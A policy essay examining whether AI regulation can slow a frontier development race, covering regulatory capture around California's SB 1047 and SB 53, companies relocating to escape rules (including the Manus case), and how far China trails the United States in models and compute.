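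According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. OpenAI opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman had told the Senate that regulation was essential. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill could harm California's innovation economy, and Newsom vetoed it despite the amendments.

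The veto is better evidence of capture than the amendments are, because companies that had publicly asked for regulation helped defeat a bill that would have regulated them. But Newsom may have vetoed the bill because he thought it was a bad one. He signed SB 53 a year later, so if the companies had captured him, the capture did not last.

### Laws the industry did not stop

Stigler's rule does not hold strictly, because Europe's AI Act burdens developers in ways they opposed. Companies fought to keep general-purpose models out of the Act. According to an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues, they also tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold for the strictest duties. The Act covers general-purpose models anyway, with fines that can reach hundreds of millions of euros. The industry had more success with the details. Birhane and colleagues cite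 an account of how successive drafts of the code of practice grew weaker, until its protections for human rights were optional.

In the United States, Congress dropped the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and New York passed the RAISE Act although the industry's largest donors wanted national rules instead. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to abandon an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he attacked the super PACs' money in his campaign for the state senate and won.

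The laws that passed were still the mild ones. In early 2024, the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would add little to their own spending but force competitors to match them. SB 53 closely fits this description, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. But a cautious legislature might have passed the same law without any lobbying. The race continues in either case, because a weak penalty has the same effect on developers whatever the reason for it.

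### Keeping newcomers out

Regulatory capture lets every company race when it weakens a rule, but it might slow the race when it keeps newcomers out. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three companies race and 53% when two do. A rule that drove out the third company would therefore make everyone safer in that model, even if its supporters cared only about profit. The public would face higher prices and less choice. The two remaining companies would also find it easier to weaken the next rule, because they would be richer and there would be fewer of them.

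Critics often accuse large developers of asking for safety rules because the rules would put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Conversable Economist (2022) explains that the economist Sam Peltzman noted that even rules which improve safety on balance can favour big companies. Small drug makers struggle with the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

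The American laws on frontier AI do not fit the accusation well. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the burden falls on incumbents rather than start-ups. This is consistent with Stigler's observation that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. He noted that the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

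Compliance also costs too little to keep out a serious competitor. Suppose it costs $10 million a year (an invented figure). That is 2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, but only 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so a company that can fund the run can also fund compliance. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made a similar point. Only three of their interviews touched on the use of AI policy against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind in recent decades.

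Some of those who warn of regulatory capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose complaints about capture suit them, and cite Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm as an example. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes this as a tactic in which an industry warns of capture to avoid regulation. The warning could still be correct, whatever the motive.

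This objection would be more convincing against a pace rule. If every developer may spend 5% of its compute on making models more capable, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, a company with ten times as many chips as its challenger can do ten times as much research. The challenger cannot catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research, because that would break the rule. The rule would largely keep the companies in their present order, so the leader would probably favour it. A training licence could have the same effect if the officials who granted it were close to the existing developers, and so could a private pact under an antitrust exemption.

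A legislature could let smaller developers spend a larger share, but this would bring back some of the race. A leading developer's position on this exception would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a pace rule, which it could support because it wants safety, a secure lead or both.

### Is a captured government the same as no government?

If a government lets its companies do as they like, those companies are for now in much the same position as states under anarchy. But the government still has its police, courts and power to tax, and other people can change how it uses them.

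Stigler thought that preaching to a captured commission was useless and that reformers had to change its political support. That support can change. Seven years after his article, Congress opened the airline industry to competition, and it later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. Disasters can have the same effect. In the 1960s, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects and deaths, governments became much stricter about testing medicines. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes the November elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress, as partly a reaction against AI data centres. States that distrust each other have no voters, judges or legislature above them that could bring about a similar change.

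A captured government can also be worse than an absent one, because it can stop others from acting. The AI Now Institute describes SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence against lawsuits for harm. A federal law that displaced state laws without an effective replacement would do similar damage. Under international anarchy, nobody has the authority to forbid countries from taking precautions.

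The more serious difficulty is that Congress may act too late. A regulator protected the airlines for 40 years before Congress intervened, and passengers overpaid for tickets in the meantime. The race to more capable AI may not last that long. Gan's main scenario takes 18 months, which would fit between two congressional elections. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but President Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. Some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to replace human programmers before then.

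Waiting for a disaster to change officials' minds is risky because nobody knows in advance how bad it will be. A serious but limited accident might lead to stricter regulation of AI, as thalidomide did for medicines. But if people permanently lost control of AI, a better regulator would be of no use.

A willing government can act quickly, as the June directive against Anthropic showed. Most of the delay would come from persuading or replacing the people in charge, and the companies can use their money and expertise to slow both.

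## Can companies escape a rule by moving?

Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies could relocate fairly easily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will draw AI development to places with little oversight. If so, a national rule might only change where the race takes place. Jurisdiction shopping is the general name for choosing or changing where to incorporate, develop or sell in order to face weaker rules.

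### Comply, leave or evade

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a game with three moves. A government first sets a rule for conduct inside its borders, where it has police, staff and information. Companies then comply, leave the country, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while hoping to serve customers in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to what companies do abroad.

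Google avoided possible liability under European copyright law by scanning the books for Google Books in the United States, where the courts accepted its defence that the copying was fair use. European copyright law did not cover copying done in America, so Google could still offer the service to Europeans.

The CLOUD Act is an example of a government extending a rule to cover what companies keep abroad. Microsoft had refused to give the FBI emails stored in a European data centre, and an appeals court ruled that it did not have to. Congress responded in 2018 by passing the Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

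Companies can foresee such a reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost a company $1 billion and that moving the regulated work abroad would cost $600 million. Moving saves $400 million if the government does nothing. If the government then extends the rule, the company has paid for the move and must comply anyway, at a total cost of $1.6 billion. More generally, if C is the cost of the rule, M the cost of moving and q the chance that the rule follows the company, moving pays only if

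M < (1 − q)C.

In the example, q must be below 40%. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even among digital companies, partly because the companies know governments can do this.

### When the host country takes a share

A company that saves money by moving can share the savings with its new host country through jobs, exports and taxes, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules weak. Most of the harm from weak rules may fall on people elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which presented itself to technology companies as the EU's low-tax, low-regulation country. As more companies came, Ireland had more reason to please them, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched some of its incentives.

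If a host country offered the company in the example a $300 million subsidy, the net cost of moving would fall to $300 million. The company would then move unless it thought there was at least a 70% chance that the rule would follow it.

The AI Act partly prevents companies from escaping its rules by moving within the EU, because the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer therefore gains little by settling in the member state with the most lenient regulator.

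Governments can respond to evasion by extending their rules, agreeing on common ones or blocking foreign products. Lancieri and colleagues expect this back-and-forth to settle, at least for a while, into one of four outcomes.

| End state | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Many local regimes** | Rules differ, but adapting a product is cheap | Consumer protection in America and Europe |
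| **Harmonisation** | Differences are costly and governments want similar things | Cooperation between antitrust authorities since the Cold War |
| **Brussels effect** | A large market is strict, and one version of a product is cheaper than two | Apple's use of USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide |
| **Fragmentation** | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google's and Meta's withdrawal from China |

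For AI they predict fragmentation, with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. Fragmentation would make common standards harder to reach. But the same security concerns are a reason to doubt that companies could easily escape a rule by moving, because a government that considers AI vital to its security would probably try to stop a leading developer from leaving.

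### What can actually move

The easiest way for a company to move is to reincorporate in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic work in San Francisco but are Delaware corporations, and they could become Texas corporations with a shareholder vote and some legal fees. This would change the law that governs disputes between their directors and shareholders, but not their duties under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, because those duties depend on the models a company trains and its revenue.

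Staff are much harder to move. A developer that left San Francisco for Austin or Abu Dhabi would have to persuade thousands of people to move their families. California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a researcher who wanted to stay could join a rival within days.

Data centres stay where they are, but a company can build its next one in another country. Building one requires land, a great deal of electricity and, in many countries, an American licence to import the chips. Lancieri and colleagues point out that large physical assets also expose a company to enforcement, because local police can seize them.

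Companies can move a training run more easily than a data center. Engineers in California can control a run in another country, and OpenAI told the British government, in a consultation on copyright, that companies make strategic decisions about where to train their models. But a frontier run still needs one of the few sites with enough chips, and the developer has to trust that nobody there will steal the model. Lancieri and colleagues expected the shortage of chips to ease and access to data to become the main constraint. If that happens, the need for chips will limit companies' choice of location less.

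Sales cannot move at all, because German customers remain in Germany. A company can only give them up.

Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, copies can spread to every country without the developer moving, and a regulator has no seller to deal with. Commercial interest is the main thing that stops a frontier developer from publishing its best model, since it would be giving competitors a product that may have cost billions.

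### Where the rule attaches

A government can regulate AI where it is developed or where it is sold. If it regulates development, it can inspect the work itself, including models a company uses only internally, but a company can escape the rule by training elsewhere. Such a rule also burdens domestic developers but not foreign ones.

A rule on sales applies to every company that wants to sell in that market, wherever it trains its models. In the formula, q is 1 from the start, so a company gains nothing by moving. The EU AI Act largely works this way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital that extends the Act to foreign providers whose systems' output is meant to be used in the Union, expressly to prevent circumvention. It also identifies a possible gap, since a company might argue that the output came from a human if a person abroad makes the final decision on an AI system's advice.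 According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Google Books problem may return, however. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it unsettled whether that law covers training outside Europe. Until a court decides, developers have some reason to train elsewhere.

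New York's RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so it would still cover a developer that closed its Manhattan office but continued to serve New Yorkers.

A government can also set conditions on how products sold in its market are made. In 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, even if the farm is in Iowa. A government could similarly bar a company from selling AI in its market if the company had broken a pace rule anywhere in the world. The threat would work as long as the company needed those sales. A developer with patient investors and a model that could automate AI research might prefer to stop selling for a year and use the model for its own research.

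### When a rule spreads abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate global markets without forcing anyone. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her as saying that "market forces alone are often sufficient", because companies choose to apply the EU's standard to their worldwide operations.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes when companies are likely to follow one market's rules everywhere. The market has to be too valuable to abandon, its rules stricter than those elsewhere, and its regulators competent enough to enforce them. Customers have to keep buying the product even if compliance makes it more expensive or slightly worse. Finally, producing two versions has to cost more than selling the strict version everywhere. That is most likely when the rule affects an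 early stage of development, because the company would then have to maintain two separate products from that point on.

One forecast was that parts of the AI Act would spread beyond the EU, especially its requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected only a limited Brussels effect. Both forecasts came before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to those rules. Hardly any company would train a second frontier model just for Europe, so if it has to test and secure the model for Europeans, Americans will probably benefit too. A consent form or a content filter is easy to vary by country, so companies may follow rules about those only in Europe.

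A limit on the pace of AI development would have little effect outside the jurisdiction that imposed it. If Europe alone banned models that exceeded such a limit, a developer could keep selling last year's model there and release the new one everywhere else. The ban would then delay Europe's access to new AI more than it slowed the race.

Companies also withhold products when they think a rule is too costly or too unclear. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe, and Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both brought AI assistants to European users in spring 2025, so at least part of the apparent withdrawal was a delay. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a Governance AI study which found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced model releases in Europe compared with the United States, and which attributed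 this to data protection rules. Europeans lose out when this happens, but about nine in ten releases were neither delayed nor blocked.

### How child labour law stopped a race between states

American states had a similar fear a century ago. By the early 1900s most limited child labour, but the limits were weak in the South, where cotton mills employed many children. Manufacturers in stricter states complained that they could not compete with goods made by cheap young workers. A legislature that wanted to protect children had to consider whether its mills would close or move to a neighbouring state. Each state was in much the same position as developer A in the earlier tables.

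In 1916, Congress passed the Keating-Owen Act, which banned shipping goods across state lines if they came from factories that employed children under 14, or that made children under 16 work more than eight hours a day or at night. The Act did not forbid child labour directly, so a mill could stay in North Carolina and keep employing children, but it would lose its customers in other states.

Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, sued to stop the law. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court struck it down five to four. The majority held that Congress could regulate trade between states but not the conditions under which people made the goods. It rejected the argument about competition because, in its view, the Constitution gave Congress no power to protect strict states from lenient ones. Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that states could manage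 their internal affairs as they liked, but that this freedom ended when they sent their products across state lines.

Congress tried again with a tax on companies that employed children, and the Court struck it down in 1922. A constitutional amendment then failed because too few states ratified it. Only the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 lasted. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), a case about wages and hours at a Georgia timber company, the Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled the decision of 1918. States could no longer use weak child labor laws to attract factories that sold to the rest of the country.

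This example has limits. According to census figures, the share of children aged 10 to 15 who worked had already fallen from about 18% in 1900 to about 5% in 1930, mostly without a federal law in force. State laws, compulsory schooling and better machines evidently reduced child labor a lot despite competition between states. The federal rule set a minimum standard for every state and left each free to be stricter, which the proposals for federal preemption of state AI laws might not do.

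It took 25 years to get from the first federal child labour act to one that the Supreme Court upheld. Congress could regulate AI much faster, because the Court has accepted since 1941 that it has this kind of power. A developer that moved from California to Texas would still be under the federal rule. But AI developers may need far less than 25 years to automate their own research.

### Threats and departures

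Technology companies have often warned that they might leave. The following are five of the best-known cases involving companies that now develop frontier AI.

| | Threat or warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, 2022** | Meta told investors that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it could not send data to America | The EU and the United States agreed new terms for data transfers in 2023, and Meta stayed |
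| **EU, 2023** | Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not | He said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it later opened several European offices |
| **California, 2024** | OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| **California, 2024** | Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a law about gender identity in schools | Both moved |
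| **California, 2025** | Press reports said OpenAI executives had discussed leaving while the state examined the company's restructuring | OpenAI denied any plan to leave, and stayed |

Only Musk carried out his threat to leave, and he did not give AI regulation as the reason. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, so one frontier developer now belongs to a company based in Texas. SB 53 still applies to xAI because the law's duties do not depend on where a company has its headquarters.

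A threat to leave can succeed even if the company stays. We don't know whether any company would have left California over SB 1047, because the bill did not become law. Meta got the data agreement it needed. Counting departures therefore doesn't show how often governments give way because they fear companies will leave.

California has reason to fear driving AI companies away. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, points out that the state's budget depends on the proceeds of AI stocks. Even so, its politicians have so far kept trying to get tougher on AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that in November the governor proposed an emergency power to shut AI down, minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI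 that helps to build its successors.

The companies also don't sound as if they plan to leave. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that planned to leave over regulation probably wouldn't ask for more of it, though it might be asking for the version it finds acceptable.

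### A pace rule would be a harder test

The lack of departures is weak evidence that companies would stay under strict rules, because the rules so far have been mild. On Gan's figures, a developer worth $400 billion would lose $11 billion if moving cost it a month of work. That is 1,100 times the $10 million a year assumed earlier for compliance, so a frontier developer would have no reason to move just to avoid publishing a safety framework.

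Suppose instead that California alone made its developers wait a year. Simply multiplying Gan's monthly cost by twelve gives a loss of 33% of the company's value, or $132 billion. If moving cost three months of work, or $33 billion, the company would save $99 billion by leaving, as long as it did not face the same rule after the move. By the formula above, it would leave unless it thought the chance of facing the rule again was at least 75%.

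Newsom's cap on self-improvement would come closer to this than any rule now in force. It is only a proposal, and he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to try it. A federal pace rule would be much harder to escape, because a company would have to leave the country.

Some industries do move quickly. In July 2017, the American securities regulator announced that its rules could apply to initial coin offerings, in which ventures raise money by selling digital tokens. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, compared eight regions over 96 months and found that Europe had about 14 more offerings a month after the announcement than its earlier level and the trend in other regions would suggest. They do not claim that the announcement caused the shift, and several European countries were trying to attract such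 ventures at the time. They also located each venture by its registered legal entity where they could, so some ventures may have moved little more than their address. A frontier AI developer would probably find it harder to move, because it needs thousands of specialists and some of the largest buildings in the world, while a coin offering needs a website and some software.

### Manus goes to Singapore

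Manus, a start-up founded in Wuhan and Beijing, makes an AI agent for tasks such as coding and market research. It shut its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Because the agent runs on other companies' models, Manus had no large data centres to leave behind. The move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese rules on transferring intellectual property and capital abroad. Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

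On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026). Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving the country during the review (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026). On 27 April, China's main planning agency ordered the parties to undo the purchase, in a one-sentence decision that gave no reasons.

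Meta's acquisition of Manus was the first completed deal that China undid under its 2021 rules on foreign investment, according to *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) by the law firm O'Melveny. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which made the new Singaporean parent largely irrelevant. O'Melveny concludes that Beijing may still be able to regulate a company with Chinese technology, founders or research, wherever it is registered.

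Meta and Manus complied. In June, Manus's original investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In August, Manus announced its return to independence (Reuters, *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By October, Yu had described the company's attempt to find opportunities beyond China as a failure (*Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, 2026).

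Manus had moved its incorporation, offices and core staff out of China, but the Chinese government still reversed the sale nine months after the company's Chinese offices closed. However, the government wanted to keep Americans from getting a valuable technology and showed no particular interest in making it safer. American courts also might not let their own government act as freely.

The US government has comparable tools, as its June directive against Anthropic showed. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. If a developer tried to leave with its best model, the government would probably become interested in such rules again.

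### Data centres in the Gulf

American developers are placing some of their computing power abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI would operate with Oracle. That November, xAI agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state. Energy, land and money attracted the companies to the Gulf. Neither project began as an escape from safety rules, and the United States had almost no safety rules at the time that were strict enough to give a company reason to leave.

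The US government also has power over these sites, because the chips need American export licences. In late 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for each of the two Gulf companies, on conditions about security and reporting. The department can refuse the next shipment, and Congress can regulate what an American company does abroad, as it did in the CLOUD Act. But once the chips have arrived, they are in a building controlled by the host country's police and courts.

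The Gulf states could play the role that Ireland played in Europe. They can offer cheap power and capital, and an Emirati state fund has already invested in OpenAI and xAI. Each large cluster built there lowers M, the cost of moving a training run, which makes the next threat to leave slightly more credible. A government that may later want a pace rule would be wise to write it into the chip licences now, while the companies and their hosts still need more chips.

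## What does a rule achieve when a foreign rival is not bound?

A government keeps some leverage over a company that moves abroad because the company still wants its old customers and chips, but a company that was always foreign may not need that country's customers or chips. This difference underlies the most common objection to national rules on AI, which is that if the United States slows its own developers, a Chinese developer will catch up and build the dangerous system anyway, where American regulators cannot inspect it.

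Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, making a version of this objection: "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." China does sometimes restrain its companies. According to the same essay, its 2021 overhaul of the technology industry cut their market value by about $1 trillion. But American rules played no part in that, and an American legislature can't count on China doing it again.

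### Leakage, in carbon and in AI

Leakage, a term used in climate policy, is the shift of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. Suppose a country puts a price on carbon, and its steelworks cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, partly by making less steel. If foreign steelworks take over some of the orders and emit 20 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 20%, and the policy has still cut total emissions by 80 tonnes. The policy would fail to reduce total emissions only if the rate reached 100%.

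A government can reduce leakage by exempting the industries most exposed to foreign competition, which weakens the policy, or by charging for carbon at the border. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. A steelmaker therefore cannot avoid paying for carbon on its European sales by producing elsewhere. Fears of foreign competition have often been greater than the damage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

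AI research does not move abroad in quite the same way. When an American developer cancels a training run, no Chinese developer takes over the work, because Chinese developers are already training as fast as their chips and money allow. They may gain customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. But they may also progress more slowly, because they learn a good deal from American models and would have less to learn from.

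On the other hand, one reckless AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while no single steelworks can ruin the climate. In Gan's model of three equal companies, a common rule cut the chance of catastrophe to 6% if all three followed it, but only to about 39% if one ignored it. A foreign rival that is months behind and short of chips should weaken the rule less than an equal competitor would.

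### A lead is time that a country can spend

Suppose a country's AI developers are 8 months ahead of a foreign rival. If their government makes them pause development for 6 months and the rival continues at the same pace, their lead falls to 2 months. A 12-month pause would put the rival 4 months ahead.

Now suppose that half of the rival's progress comes from following the home developers. Any delay at home then delays the rival by half as long. During a 12-month halt, the rival advances by only 6 months, and the home developers still lead by 2 months.

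If L is the lead, D the delay and s the share of the delay that passes to the rival, the remaining lead is

L − (1 − s)D.

If a rule delays American developers by D months and a share s of that delay passes on to the foreign rival, a lead of L months runs out when D = L/(1 − s). An 8-month lead runs out after 8 months of delay if none of it passes on, and after 16 months if half does. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. By this formula, those estimates imply that between a third and two thirds of the delay would pass on to China.

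The formula also helps assess the claim that the danger arrives anyway. Suppose the home developers are on course to build a dangerous model on a certain date, and the rival is 8 months behind them. The table shows the home developers' remaining lead (negative if the rival is ahead) and how much later the first dangerous model appears anywhere.

| Halt at home | Lead if nothing passes on | First dangerous model delayed by | Lead if half passes on | First dangerous model delayed by |
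|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 2 months | 6 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| **12 months** | −4 months | 8 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| **18 months** | −10 months | 8 months | −1 month | 17 months |

In the worst case, a foreign developer still builds a dangerous model, but 8 months later than a domestic one would have. A national rule can cause this delay because it binds the developers who would otherwise build such a model first. Someone who considers a dangerous Chinese model much worse than a dangerous American one may still think the delay isn't worth it.

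The example leaves out a lot. The share that passes to the rival would probably shrink as the rival drew level and had less left to copy, so overtaking should be harder than catching up. Eight months may bring far more progress once AI does most of the research. A rival that sees a chance to win might speed up, or its government might decide to slow down too. The home government could end the halt early if the rival came close, as the AI Futures Project suggests, but it would have to know how close the rival was. The example also leaves open whether anyone uses the time to make AI safer.

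### How far behind is China?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier.

Most other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones in September. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The writer Dan Wang put the leading American labs six to nine months ahead in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November.

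Benchmark scores make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October. On Raschka's index, the gap was 8% in December, when Kimi scored 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

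The gap in compute is very large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the servers could draw, judging by the size and number of cooling units in satellite images, and on which chips are probably inside, judging by Huawei's sales. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about 8 times as much as the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will not reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s until early 2028.

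For the two countries as a whole, Wang puts the American advantage in computing power at about 7 to 1, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9 to 1. The gap in production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China has more than Huawei's production alone would provide because it also uses American chips, some bought before the export controls and some smuggled in.

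### Why the measures disagree

A gap in benchmark scores does not correspond to a fixed length of time. The gap almost disappears on an easy test, where both countries' models score near the top, and opens again on a hard new one. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to measure models from different years.

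A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released. Headlines about the gap are therefore unreliable in the week of a big release in either country.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed Moonshot's earlier model well below the newest frontier models. For someone who fears cyberattacks by AI, the lag on cyber skills is more relevant than the lag on a general index.

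All these figures cover only models that outsiders can use. Developers in both countries have better models internally, and a pace rule would apply to those. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than it looks.

A country can have far less compute than its rival and still build models that score nearly as well on benchmarks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a rival with less compute can carry out a comparable training run by using fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers. It can also skip many experiments by copying the results of others.

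### What extra compute is worth in a slowdown

Parrack thinks the advantage in chips matters more than a lead in months, because the lead can run out during a pause but the chip advantage remains. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On that estimate, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

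If a Chinese developer spends half its compute on research, then on these figures an American one could match its speed by spending 14% of its own (50% divided by 3.5). A common limit of 14% would severely restrict American companies but would not make them fall behind the Chinese developer.

The AI Futures Project's plan allows American developers to use only 5% of their compute to make models more capable. An American developer would then have 35% as much compute for this research as its Chinese rival and progress about 59% as fast. Its lead would shrink by about 5 months a year, so an 8-month lead would last about 20 months.

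The square root is a guess, and the comparison assumes that the Chinese developers stay separate. China could instead pool its chips in one national project. The United States would still have nine times as much compute in total, but if five American companies split it evenly, each would have only 1.8 times as much as that project.

### Withholding chips

Export controls on chips are a crude way to extend a domestic limit on pace to foreign developers, who don't have to obey the limit but have less compute to exceed it. In the example, half of the rival's progress came from its own work. If a chip shortage slowed that work by a third, the rival would gain 4 months instead of 6 during a 12-month halt, and the home developers would still lead by 4 months.

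The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China is short of them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

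It is harder to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected the capability gap to widen as the controls took hold, but it has not clearly widened on the measures above. Chinese developers also have less money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

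Smugglers have moved many chips through Singapore and Malaysia. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling and 10 times as much with it. The agency in charge of stopping the smugglers had about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

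Legal chip sales could do more damage than smuggling. The same projection fell to about 2 times if Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, Pensalwar (2026) expected new controls from Congress but did not think they would be enough.

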